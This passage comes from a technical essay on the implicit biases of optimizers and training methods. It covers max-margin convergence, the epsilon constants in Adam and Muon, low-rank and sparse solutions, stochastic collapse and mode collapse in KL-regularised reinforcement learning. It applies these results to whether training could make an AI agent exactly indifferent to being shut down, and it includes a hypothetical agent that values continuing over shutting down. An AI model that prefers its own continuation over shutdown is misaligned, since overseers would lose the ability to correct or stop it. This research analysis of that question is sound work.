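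The analogy with maximum margin would support exact indifference if the training loss kept falling as the values of continuing and shutting down got closer together, however close they already were. A loss that stopped falling once the agent complied in every training episode would be more like the hinge loss.

### The optimizer decides how to measure the margin

A gradient step lowers the loss more, to first order, than any other move of the same Euclidean length. Measuring length with a different norm gives a different update rule, and all such rules are called steepest descent. If length is the largest change to any single weight (the max norm), the best move changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, for the exponential loss and bounded step sizes, steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest possible margin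 in that norm, from any starting point.

A single training example at $(2,1)$ shows the difference. From the origin, ordinary gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$, while sign descent moves along $(1,1)$. When both directions are scaled to Euclidean length 1, $(2,1)$ has the larger margin, 2.24 against 2.12, but when they are scaled so that the largest weight is 1, $(1,1)$ has the larger margin, 3 against 2.5. In both runs the loss falls as $w \cdot x$ grows, and the update rule determines which direction increases $w \cdot x$ most efficiently.

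Developers mostly train large models with optimizers other than plain gradient descent, and the solutions these optimizers approach depend on small details. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, which makes its steps resemble sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the maximum margin in the max norm for two-class problems. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves the same for any number of classes.

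Both proofs leave out $\epsilon$, a small constant that practical versions of Adam add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Its default in PyTorch is $10^{-8}$. On separable data, the gradients shrink toward zero and eventually fall far below $\epsilon$. Adam then divides by nearly the same number for every weight, so it takes ordinary gradient steps and moves toward the ordinary maximum margin.

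The classifier takes much longer to change than the steps do. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, analyze Adam when every update uses the whole dataset. If the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, the steps become gradient-like after a number of updates proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$, but the number needed to get within a fixed distance of the best ordinary margin grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. The weight vector is already long by the time the steps change, so turning it takes much more movement. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with $\epsilon = 10^{-11}$, the steps had become almost pure gradient steps while about 83% of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis also saw both phases, and considered the second to need "unrealistically long training periods" at typical values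 of $\epsilon$. In practice, then, the solution Adam favors in these problems is often the early one, which it would leave if training continued long enough.

Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, has a similar problem. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and is designed to equalize the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along different directions. Earlier work had shown that exact equalization leads to the maximum margin in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. In practice, Muon approximates the equalization with five rounds of a polynomial formula, and it too adds a small constant, $10^{-7}$, to a divisor. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with these two changes and suitably small steps, Muon has the same target as plain gradient descent.

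Their test case is the matrix version of the example at $(2,1)$, a single training example with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent makes the ratio of the two diagonal weights 2, and idealized Muon makes it 1. In runs of 500,000 updates, practical Muon's ratio moved toward 2. With the constant removed and the five rounds kept, the ratio is between 0.56 and 0.75, which doesn't maximize the margin in either norm. The theorems cover linear classifiers trained on the whole dataset at once, so we can't infer from them which margin, if any, a language model trained with Muon is heading toward.

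Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the ordinary maximum margin when it processes one example at a time, and the max-norm margin when it processes them all at once. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit of AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, can depend on the starting point and the step size. AdaGrad divides each update by the accumulated size of all past gradients. This total stays finite on separable data, so the first few steps have a permanent effect.

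Even here, where the loss pulls steadily and the mathematics is unusually clean, a constant that programmers added for numerical convenience can change which exact target training approaches. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get an exact safety property from an optimizer's implicit bias.

### Deep networks

The theory is weaker for deep networks. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A ReLU network without bias terms is an example, with $L$ equal to its number of layers. Because larger parameters inflate the output, networks are compared by their normalized margin, which is the smallest output toward the correct label on any training example, divided by the $L$th power of the parameter vector's length.

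Lyu and Li prove that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalized margin shrinks to zero. They also show that any direction the parameters settle toward satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximizing the margin, which an optimum normally has to satisfy. Only the maximum-margin separator satisfies them for a linear classifier, but other solutions can for a deep network, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest margin there. The theorem covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, and gradient descent with finite steps only for smooth networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) credits later work by Ji and Telgarsky with showing that the direction of the parameters converges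 under gradient flow.

Lyu and Li also measured the margin in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin was about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) and still rising slowly. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$ in the same number of epochs, and the loss fell below $10^{-800}$. The maximum margin is therefore at least $1.2\times10^{-3}$, so the constant-rate run had reached at most 15% of it after far more training than is usual on this dataset.

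Soudry and colleagues saw a similar slow drift in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The network made no training errors at epoch 2,000, and its error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9% between epochs 400 and 4,000. Over the same period, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

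The theory fits language models less well than it fits these networks. The same few words can have several continuations in the training text, so a model cannot bring the loss to zero by getting every example right, and the argument about ever-growing weights does not apply directly. The claim that gradient descent finds the maximum margin has been proved for linear classifiers and partly proved for some deep networks. It is at most a loose analogy for the systems whose shutdown behavior is in dispute.

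### Neural collapse

Image classifiers can come much closer to another exact-looking arrangement, which Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. They trained three families of networks on seven image datasets, well past the point of near-zero training error. In the last layer before the output, the internal vectors for images of the same class bunched together around their average. The class averages, measured from their common center, moved toward equal lengths and equal angles between each pair. With three classes the angles approach 120°, and with $K$ classes their cosine approaches $-1/(K-1)$.

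The loss and weight decay favor this structure too. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) analyzed a simplified model that treats the last layer's vectors as free parameters, with equally common classes, cross-entropy loss and weight decay. They proved that only fully collapsed arrangements minimize the total loss, and that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. The symmetrical arrangement keeps the classes apart with the smallest penalty on vector length. When some classes are much more common than others, the lowest-loss arrangement is generally less symmetrical.

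A language model can be seen as a classifier that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), with one class per token. It usually cannot reach the full collapse seen in image classifiers, because $K$ equally spaced class averages need at least $K-1$ dimensions, and the smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency, and the preceding text does not determine which one comes next. The pull toward collapse is still present, however. Robert Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories and found that several measures moved toward collapse as they enlarged the models and trained them for longer.

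## Structure the optimizer favors: low rank and sparsity

Low-rank and sparse solutions are a harder case for critics of indifference than the maximum margin, because they often fit the training data no better than other solutions training could have reached. Premise 2 is that any pull toward such structure comes from the loss or the optimizer. If the loss is the same with or without the structure, some part of the optimizer must be responsible, and we can test a candidate by removing it and checking whether the structure disappears.

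### Products of small weights

Suppose that a model has to learn a number $s$ from data. If it stores the number in a single weight $w$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(w-s)^2$, gradient flow moves $w$ at the rate $s-w$. Now suppose that the model stores the number as a product, $w=uv$, with $u=v$ at the start. The gradient for each weight then contains the other weight as a factor, and the algebra gives

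$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,(s-w).$$

The product grows in proportion to its own size, so while it is small it grows exponentially, at a rate of $2s$.

If two such products have $s=2$ and $s=1$, and every weight starts at 0.001, both products start at one millionth. The product with $s=2$ is half learned at time 3.6, when the one with $s=1$ has only reached 0.0014. The one with $s=1$ is half learned at time 6.9. If a single weight starting at zero replaced each product, both would be half learned at time 0.7. A product with no signal in the data ($s=0$) stays at almost exactly one millionth.

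A two-layer linear network learns the singular directions of the correlation between inputs and outputs. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that the weights along each direction initially grow as $e^{st}$, where $s$ is the direction's singular value and $t$ is training time. If the singular values all differ, a network that starts with small random weights becomes approximately rank one, then rank two, and so on, lingering near saddle points between these stages. In other architectures, training can add ReLU kinks, convolutional kernels or attention heads one at a time. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that in the best direction for a deep ReLU network to leave the saddle where all weights are zero, the largest singular value of layer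 $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other.

If the data determine every component and training lasts long enough, the network eventually learns them all, so its low rank is temporary. The bias has a lasting effect when many solutions fit the data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solve one such case exactly in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Their model is linear, but it stores each coefficient as a difference of two squares, $p^2-m^2$, with every $p$ and $m$ starting at the same value $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, gradient flow approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values), which is usually sparse. It approaches the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm as $\alpha$ grows.

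The earlier least-squares example had one input, $(1,2)$, and a perfect fit needed $w_1+2w_2=1$. The fit with the smallest L1 norm is $(0, 0.5)$, since $w_2$ contributes twice as much to the output as $w_1$ does. The formula in Woodworth and colleagues gives these endpoints:

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 |

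All three solutions fit the data perfectly. The first is close to $(0.2, 0.4)$, where ordinary gradient descent from zero ends up. The last is nearly sparse, and its run differed from the first only in starting scale.

Getting close to the sparse solution can require an extremely small initialization. In this example, $w_1$ falls to 0.01 when $\alpha$ is about 0.014. If the input were $(1, 1.1)$, making the two features almost equally useful, $\alpha$ would have to be about $2\times10^{-11}$. Woodworth and colleagues find that the required scale is generally exponentially small, and suggest that this is why experimenters have struggled to demonstrate the effect in matrix problems.

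Most of the components that end near zero in these examples started there and never grew. An agent could end up nearly indifferent to shutdown in the same way if its preference were a product of tiny weights and training never increased that product. But developers usually train a language model to act as an agent after pretraining it on text, and by then its weights are no longer tiny.

Small starting weights can make the final loss worse. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, most neurons line up with a few directions while their weights are still small. This makes the network sparse, meaning that a few neurons could replace all of them. They also construct a simple dataset on which this early alignment leaves training stuck at a point that does not fit the data, no matter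 how many neurons the network has or how long it trains.

Changing the update rule can remove the low-rank bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a linear network on a toy translation task with seven input and seven output formats. Each input format encoded the same four numbers differently, and the network had to produce the right vector for each number. Training covered 14 of the 49 format pairs, and every pair shared one 64-by-64 hidden layer.

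With stochastic gradient descent, the hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task, and the network also handled the 35 pairs held out of training. With a simplified version of Muon, the network fit the training pairs just as well, but its hidden layer had a much higher rank and it failed on the held-out pairs. Muon equalizes the sizes of the components in each update, so strong components no longer grow faster than weak ones. Since both runs used the same data, network and loss, the low rank came from the optimizer. Dragutinović and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon, so results about the low-rank bias of gradient descent may not apply to some current language models.

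### Weight decay on products

Weight decay also treats products differently from single weights. If a model stores $w$ in one weight, decay of strength $\lambda$ acts like adding $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ to the loss. The best compromise with $\tfrac12(w-s)^2$ is then $w = s/(1+\lambda)$, which is smaller than $s$ but never zero. If $w=uv$, decay acts on each factor, which is like adding $\tfrac12\lambda(u^2+v^2)$. Since $(|u|-|v|)^2$ cannot be negative,

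$$\tfrac12(u^2+v^2) \ge |uv|,$$

with equality when $|u|=|v|$. The smallest penalty for a given product is therefore $\lambda|w|$. The slope of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ fades as $w$ approaches zero, but the slope of $\lambda|w|$ stays at $\lambda$ all the way down. A component with $s$ below $\lambda$ therefore goes to zero, and any other settles at $s-\lambda$.

For matrices, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, takes the place of $|w|$. Let $W=UV^\top$, and write the singular value decomposition of $W$ as $PSQ^\top$, where $S$ is diagonal and contains the singular values, while $P$ and $Q$ have perpendicular columns of length 1. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, then

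$$\operatorname{Tr}(S) = \operatorname{Tr}(P^\top U V^\top Q) \le \|P^\top U\|\,\|Q^\top V\| \le \|U\|\,\|V\| \le \tfrac12\left(\|U\|^2+\|V\|^2\right).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, the second holds because multiplying by $P^\top$ or $Q^\top$ cannot increase the norm, and the third is the scalar inequality again. Every step is an equality when $U=P\sqrt S$ and $V=Q\sqrt S$. So for a fixed $W$, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|U\|^2+\|V\|^2)$ is the nuclear norm of $W$.

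Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the gap between the two sides closes exponentially fast under gradient flow with this penalty, provided the weights stay bounded. The pressure toward low rank therefore begins long before training converges. Suppose the target matrix has singular values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\lambda=0.4$. A product of two matrices ends with singular values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so its rank falls from 3 to 2, while a single matrix ends with 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14 and keeps rank 3. The same decay lowers the rank only when the model stores the matrix as a product.

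Attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different tokens, contain two such products. The product of the "query" and "key" matrices determines which tokens the layer attends to, and the product of the "value" and "projection" matrices determines what information it passes on. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both products. In LLaMA 2, which has 7 billion parameters, they found that the two sides of the inequality were almost equal in the attention layers. We would expect this if weight decay were penalizing the nuclear norm, but it doesn't show how far the rank fell.

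More recent evidence suggests that weight decay has only a weak effect on rank at ordinary settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* confirms that stronger decay lowers the rank of the query–key and value–projection products in models with a billion parameters, but at the default strength of 0.1 both stayed close to full rank. A strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product and left the value–projection product nearly full rank. In another family of models, the rank of the value–projection product barely changed up to a strength of 1.0, but at higher strengths both the rank and the models' performance collapsed. So an optimizer can favor a property in a large model without getting the model close to it, because reducing the loss pushes the weights in the other direction.

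### Large steps and flat minima

Large steps keep gradient descent away from sharp minima. With step size $\eta$, each step near a minimum with curvature $\kappa$ multiplies the distance to it by $1-\eta\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is more than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so the steps overshoot by more each time. The sharpness at a point is the largest curvature there, and training generally can't settle where the sharpness is above $2/\eta$.

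Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), in *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, study the loss $\tfrac12(1-xy)^2$ of the earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Every point with $xy=1$ is a minimum, and its sharpness is $x^2+y^2$, which is also the squared norm of the weights. The flattest minima are therefore the balanced ones, $x=y=1$ and $x=y=-1$, with a sharpness of 2. At every stable step size tested, the median run from a grid of starting points ended with a sharpness close to 2, and runs ended near the balanced minima but not exactly on them.

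Gradient flow never changes $x^2-y^2$, so this drift toward balance comes from the finite steps. The stability limit only caps sharpness, so it allows a range of minima around the balanced ones. With a step size of 0.5, it allows any minimum with $x$ between 0.52 and 1.93 (or the same range with both signs reversed). With a step size of 0.9, the range is 0.79 to 1.26, and it shrinks to a point only as the step size approaches 1. Reaching exact balance also requires the slow drift described earlier, which often fades before it is complete.

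In this example the flattest minima also have the smallest norm, but in larger networks the two biases can conflict. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares networks that start from the same weights and train with different step sizes $\eta$, mostly on 5,000 images of handwritten digits or small photographs. Below a critical step size, the final sharpness and norm hardly depended on $\eta$. Above it, as $\eta$ increased, the sharpness fell roughly as $2/\eta$ while the L1, ordinary and nuclear norms of the weights rose. The same pattern appeared in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in a vision transformer.

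The critical value is 2 divided by the greatest sharpness that gradient flow would reach on its way to the same loss. For some datasets and losses, but not all, networks did best on new images at step sizes between the extremes. The paper also proves, for a very simple linear network, that neither the flattest solution nor the one with the smallest L1 norm has the lowest expected error on new data. Larger steps can make a network flatter while raising its nuclear norm, so anyone who says that gradient descent favors simple solutions has to specify the kind of simplicity and the step size.

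### Gradient noise

Those experiments used the whole dataset at every step. The random batches in stochastic gradient descent add noise that could move the parameters away from any exact structure, but this noise disappears at some parameter values.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (*Stochastic Collapse*, 2023) study invariant sets, which are sets of parameter values that stochastic gradient descent never leaves once it is inside, whatever the batches, batch size and learning rate. If a hidden neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function outputs zero at zero, the gradient for these parameters is zero on every example, so the neuron stays switched off. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, their gradients are identical, so they stay identical. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has 3,000 invariant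 sets in which a particular neuron is switched off and about 1.5 million in which a particular pair is identical. Zhang and colleagues show that attention heads can stay identical or switched off in the same way under gradient flow.

A random start almost never lies exactly in one of these sets, but it can lie close to one. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) describes a small network that starts with two almost identical neurons. The difference between them grew during training but stayed small for much of the run. A network that starts near an invariant set can therefore stay near it for a while, even if training doesn't move it any closer.

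Noise can supply that pull, and a coin-flipping game shows how. Suppose each flip multiplies a number by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 flips the expected value is about 130 times the starting value. But one rise and one fall together multiply the number by 0.9, so a typical run, with 50 of each, ends at about 0.5% of the starting value. A few very lucky runs account for the high average.

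Geometric Brownian motion is the continuous version of this game:

$$d\theta = \mu\theta\,dt + \zeta\theta\,dB.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average growth rate, $dB$ is a random increment and $\zeta$ sets the size of the noise. Both terms are proportional to $\theta$, so zero is an invariant set. The logarithm of $\theta$ drifts at the rate $\mu-\tfrac12\zeta^2$. If $\mu$ is positive but less than $\tfrac12\zeta^2$, the average of $\theta$ grows while almost every run shrinks to zero.

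Training behaves like this near an invariant set. With one parameter and an invariant point at $\theta=0$, the slope of the loss is approximately $L''(0)\theta$, where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero. Let $D(\theta)$ be half the variance that gradient noise adds per unit of time. It is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and since the noise vanishes at zero, its size nearby is proportional to $\theta$. Substituting $\mu=-L''(0)$ and $\zeta^2=D''(0)$ into the drift of the logarithm gives the condition that Chen and colleagues prove. The point attracts training if

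$$L''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0) > 0,$$

and does not if the sum is negative. Attraction here means that runs which start close enough stay close, with probability as near to 1 as we like. Their theorem concerns a continuous approximation to stochastic gradient descent, and for networks with many parameters they prove only a sufficient condition.

The first term is positive when the loss favors $\theta=0$. But the sum can be positive even when the first term is negative, so noise can hold training at a saddle or a local maximum. For example, the loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0, where its curvature is −1. With noise of size $\zeta\theta$, the condition holds when $\zeta$ is more than $\sqrt2$. When Chen and colleagues simulated this kind of loss, runs with little noise settled around the two minima, while runs with noise above the threshold collapsed onto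 the local maximum.

This result helps defenders of indifference more than any result about margins does. Training can approach a measure-zero set even when the loss pushes it away from that set, so proving that the loss never favors indifference would not settle the dispute. Critics also need premise 4, that the optimizer does not favor indifference.

Chen and colleagues tested whether collapse happens in real networks by training two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on small color photographs. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their size. After training, many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts, but changing the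 batch size had more complicated effects.

The collapse continued after training loss and accuracy on new images leveled off at about 10,000 steps. Keeping the learning rate high for longer left fewer distinct neurons and led to higher accuracy once the rate came down. In a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues show that noise of size $\zeta$ suppresses any component whose strength in the data is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ lowers this threshold, so components just below the old threshold start to grow again, though slowly if they had shrunk a lot. Structure that looks exact but depends on noise can therefore break down later in the same training run. The experiments also measured weights only to within 10%, which is far from exact equality.

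### Where invariant sets come from

Vanished and identical neurons are invariant because of symmetries in the network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, does not change what the network computes. With some activation functions, neither does reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues prove a general theorem. Let $Q$ be a symmetric or orthogonal matrix that acts on the parameters. If replacing $\theta$ with $Q\theta$ leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, then the parameters that $Q$ does not move,

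$$A=\{\theta : Q\theta=\theta\},$$

form an invariant set. The symmetry may be approximate, as long as the change in loss shrinks faster than the distance to $A$. This lets the theorem cover functions like GELU, which are only roughly symmetric around zero.

Suppose the symmetry is exact, so that $\ell(Q\theta)=\ell(\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Differentiating both sides gives $Q^\top\nabla\ell(Q\theta)=\nabla\ell(\theta)$. At a point in $A$, $Q\theta=\theta$, so the gradient $g$ satisfies $Q^\top g=g$. If $Q$ is symmetric or orthogonal, then $Qg=g$ too. The gradient therefore also lies in $A$, and a step along it cannot leave $A$.

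*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) shows how weight decay can make such a set attractive. If $Q$ is a reflection, a point and its mirror image have the same loss, and the point halfway between them has a smaller norm. With strong enough decay, every minimum of the loss plus the penalty lies on the mirror. For example, reversing the signs of both weights leaves the product $uv$ unchanged and moves every point except $u=v=0$. That point is a saddle when $s$ is positive, but weight decay stronger than $s$ turns it into a minimum, which is why decay removed the weak components earlier.

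Noise can have the same effect as weight decay. In Ziyin's experiments with linear regression and matrix factorization, stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate converged to sparse and low-rank solutions without weight decay. Removing the symmetry eliminated these structures.

Exact indifference could benefit from a symmetry only if some transformation of the parameters swapped the value of continuing with the value of shutting down and left the loss on every training example unchanged. An agent that valued continuing at 3 and shutting down at 1 would then have to do exactly as well in training as one with the values reversed. This is unlikely if the agent can shut itself down during training, because the second agent might stop before finishing its tasks. The architecture does not supply such a symmetry either. Neurons in a layer are interchangeable whatever the data, but continuing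 and shutting down are different events, and a network learns about them from different inputs. A designer could try to build the symmetry in, and Ziyin gives a method for adding artificial symmetries.

If the loss doesn't depend on the difference between the two values, the symmetry holds automatically, but it doesn't by itself draw training toward equal values. Suppose that a network stores the difference in a parameter $d$ that never affects the loss. Reversing the sign of $d$ then leaves the loss unchanged, so the theorem implies that $d=0$ is an invariant set. But $d=0.5$ and every other value are invariant too, because no training example ever gives $d$ a gradient. Without a gradient there is no gradient noise, so both terms in the condition for attraction are zero. Only weight decay can still move $d$, and its pull depends on how the network stores the two values, as in the earlier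 example.

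## What training does to properties the loss is silent about

When nothing in training favors a property, a model's distance from it can stay the same, drift at random, or change as a by-product of other learning. Reinforcement learning can produce all three outcomes when two answers to a question earn the same reward.

Suppose a language model answers a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and both answers earn a reward of 1. Every split between A and B has the same expected reward, so the split is loss-neutral. The difference in value between continuing and shutting down may also be loss-neutral, but the split is much easier to measure. The split is not a direct measure of preference, because an exactly indifferent agent could still pick A 90% of the time.

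### A penalty that preserves the old ratio

Developers often penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The standard penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the reference model's probability, $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the condition for a maximum includes a constant $c$:

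$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right) + c = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, shows that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. The ratio between the two answers is therefore

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(R(A)-R(B))/\beta}.$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at nine to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that changing $\beta$ does not affect this. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a case with several equally good answers and one bad one in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. If training with the penalty converges, the good answers keep their original proportions.

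So the penalty pulls the split toward the reference model's. The split would be even only if B's reward exceeded A's by exactly $\beta\log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting rewards this way when a designer wants the model to use all the good answers equally.

The old ratio stays the same only if the rewards are exactly equal. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) use the same kind of argument in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* to show that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent a model from concentrating on one strategy when reward differences are large compared with $\beta$. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, accuracy eventually dropped sharply under all five standard training recipes, including one with a KL penalty.

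The formula also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model cannot, a weak penalty favors concentrated policies, because even a small gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of variety. In the example, dropping answer B raises the KL divergence by only 0.105. At $\beta=0.001$, a policy that dropped it would score higher if it also raised accuracy by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points.

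### Random drift without the penalty

A simple policy-gradient method without the penalty gives each answer a score, $z_A$ or $z_B$, and the model picks A with probability $p = e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B})$. The difference $\omega = z_A - z_B$ is the log-odds of A, which is zero for an even split and about 2.2 for a 90–10 split. At each step the model gives an answer and earns a reward $r$, and training makes that answer more likely in proportion to $r-b$, where $b$ is a baseline. The log-odds change by

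$$\Delta\omega = \begin{cases} +2\eta\,(r-b)(1-p) & \text{if the model answers A,}\\ -2\eta\,(r-b)\,p & \text{if it answers B.}\end{cases}$$

The first case happens with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the expected change is

$$2\eta\,(r-b)\,\big[p(1-p) - (1-p)p\big] = 0.$$

If the baseline equals the common reward, every individual change is zero too, and the split never moves. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so the update is zero when every answer in the group earns the same reward.

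Without a baseline, individual steps still move the log-odds. With $r=1$, a step size of 0.1 and a 90–10 split, answering A raises the log-odds by 0.02 and answering B lowers them by 0.18. These changes cancel on average, but not necessarily within a single run. From an even split, the first step moves the log-odds by 0.1 in a random direction, and after 100 steps a typical run has drifted to roughly 70–30 toward A or B.

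The standard deviation of a step is $2\eta r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at an even split and shrinks toward zero as the probability of one answer approaches 1. The noise therefore drives runs away from an even split quickly, and they linger near the extremes. In the previous section, by contrast, gradient noise could hold training near an invariant set because the noise vanished there.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) proves a version of this for any number of correct options. Once a model never makes mistakes, further training without a baseline or a KL penalty cannot reduce its expected divergence from an even split among the correct options. With two options, this is because the divergence is a convex function of the log-odds, so random changes to the log-odds that average to zero raise the divergence on average.

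In a test of the theory, a small transformer was trained to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other output. Accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%, but the number of different valid paths in 100 attempts kept falling until the model produced only one for each pair of endpoints. Adding a KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered training accuracy.

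### When some answers are wrong

A real model also gives wrong answers, and learning to avoid them changes the split between the correct ones. Let wrong answers have probability $p_W$ and earn nothing, while A and B still earn 1. Under gradient flow on expected reward, each option's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward is $1-p_W$, so A and B each exceed it by $p_W$, and

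$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = p_W\,(p_A - p_B).$$

The more likely answer's lead grows for as long as the model makes any mistakes. Subtracting a baseline does not prevent this, since it does not change the expected update. The equation is a special case of a theorem in Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*.

The flow conserves $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$, so we can calculate the split between A and B at any error rate. The table shows this split for a model that starts with probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for wrong answers.

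| Wrong answers | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

Sinha and colleagues describe the ratio of A to B as growing exponentially. With equal rewards it grows much more slowly, because the push toward A weakens as the wrong answers disappear. At low error rates, cutting errors tenfold only about triples the ratio, which grows roughly as the square root of training time. The ratio has no upper limit, though, so A's share still approaches 100%.

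Under this flow, an exactly even split between A and B stays even, but any small imbalance grows, even though every split earns the same reward. This gives a critic of indifference a stronger claim than premise 4, which requires only that the optimizer not favor the property. But the effect occurs only when a model chooses between the options during training, so it would not change a preference that never affects behavior in training.

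A designer can reverse the push by changing the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the model produces it, and treat that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. For A and B, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -2\,(p_A-p_B),$$

so the likelier answer now loses ground until the two are equal. They tested the idea on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO concentrated on one region even with a bonus for randomness, while the modified version covered all four. Equal probability became an attractor because the designers gave training a signal that favors it.

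### Equal rewards in language models

Language models trained on automatically checked answers lose variety, as predicted. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, such as coloring the points of a network so that connected points differ. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. They measure diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

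Reinforcement learning reduced diversity in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five types of problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one method, this number was as low as 22.

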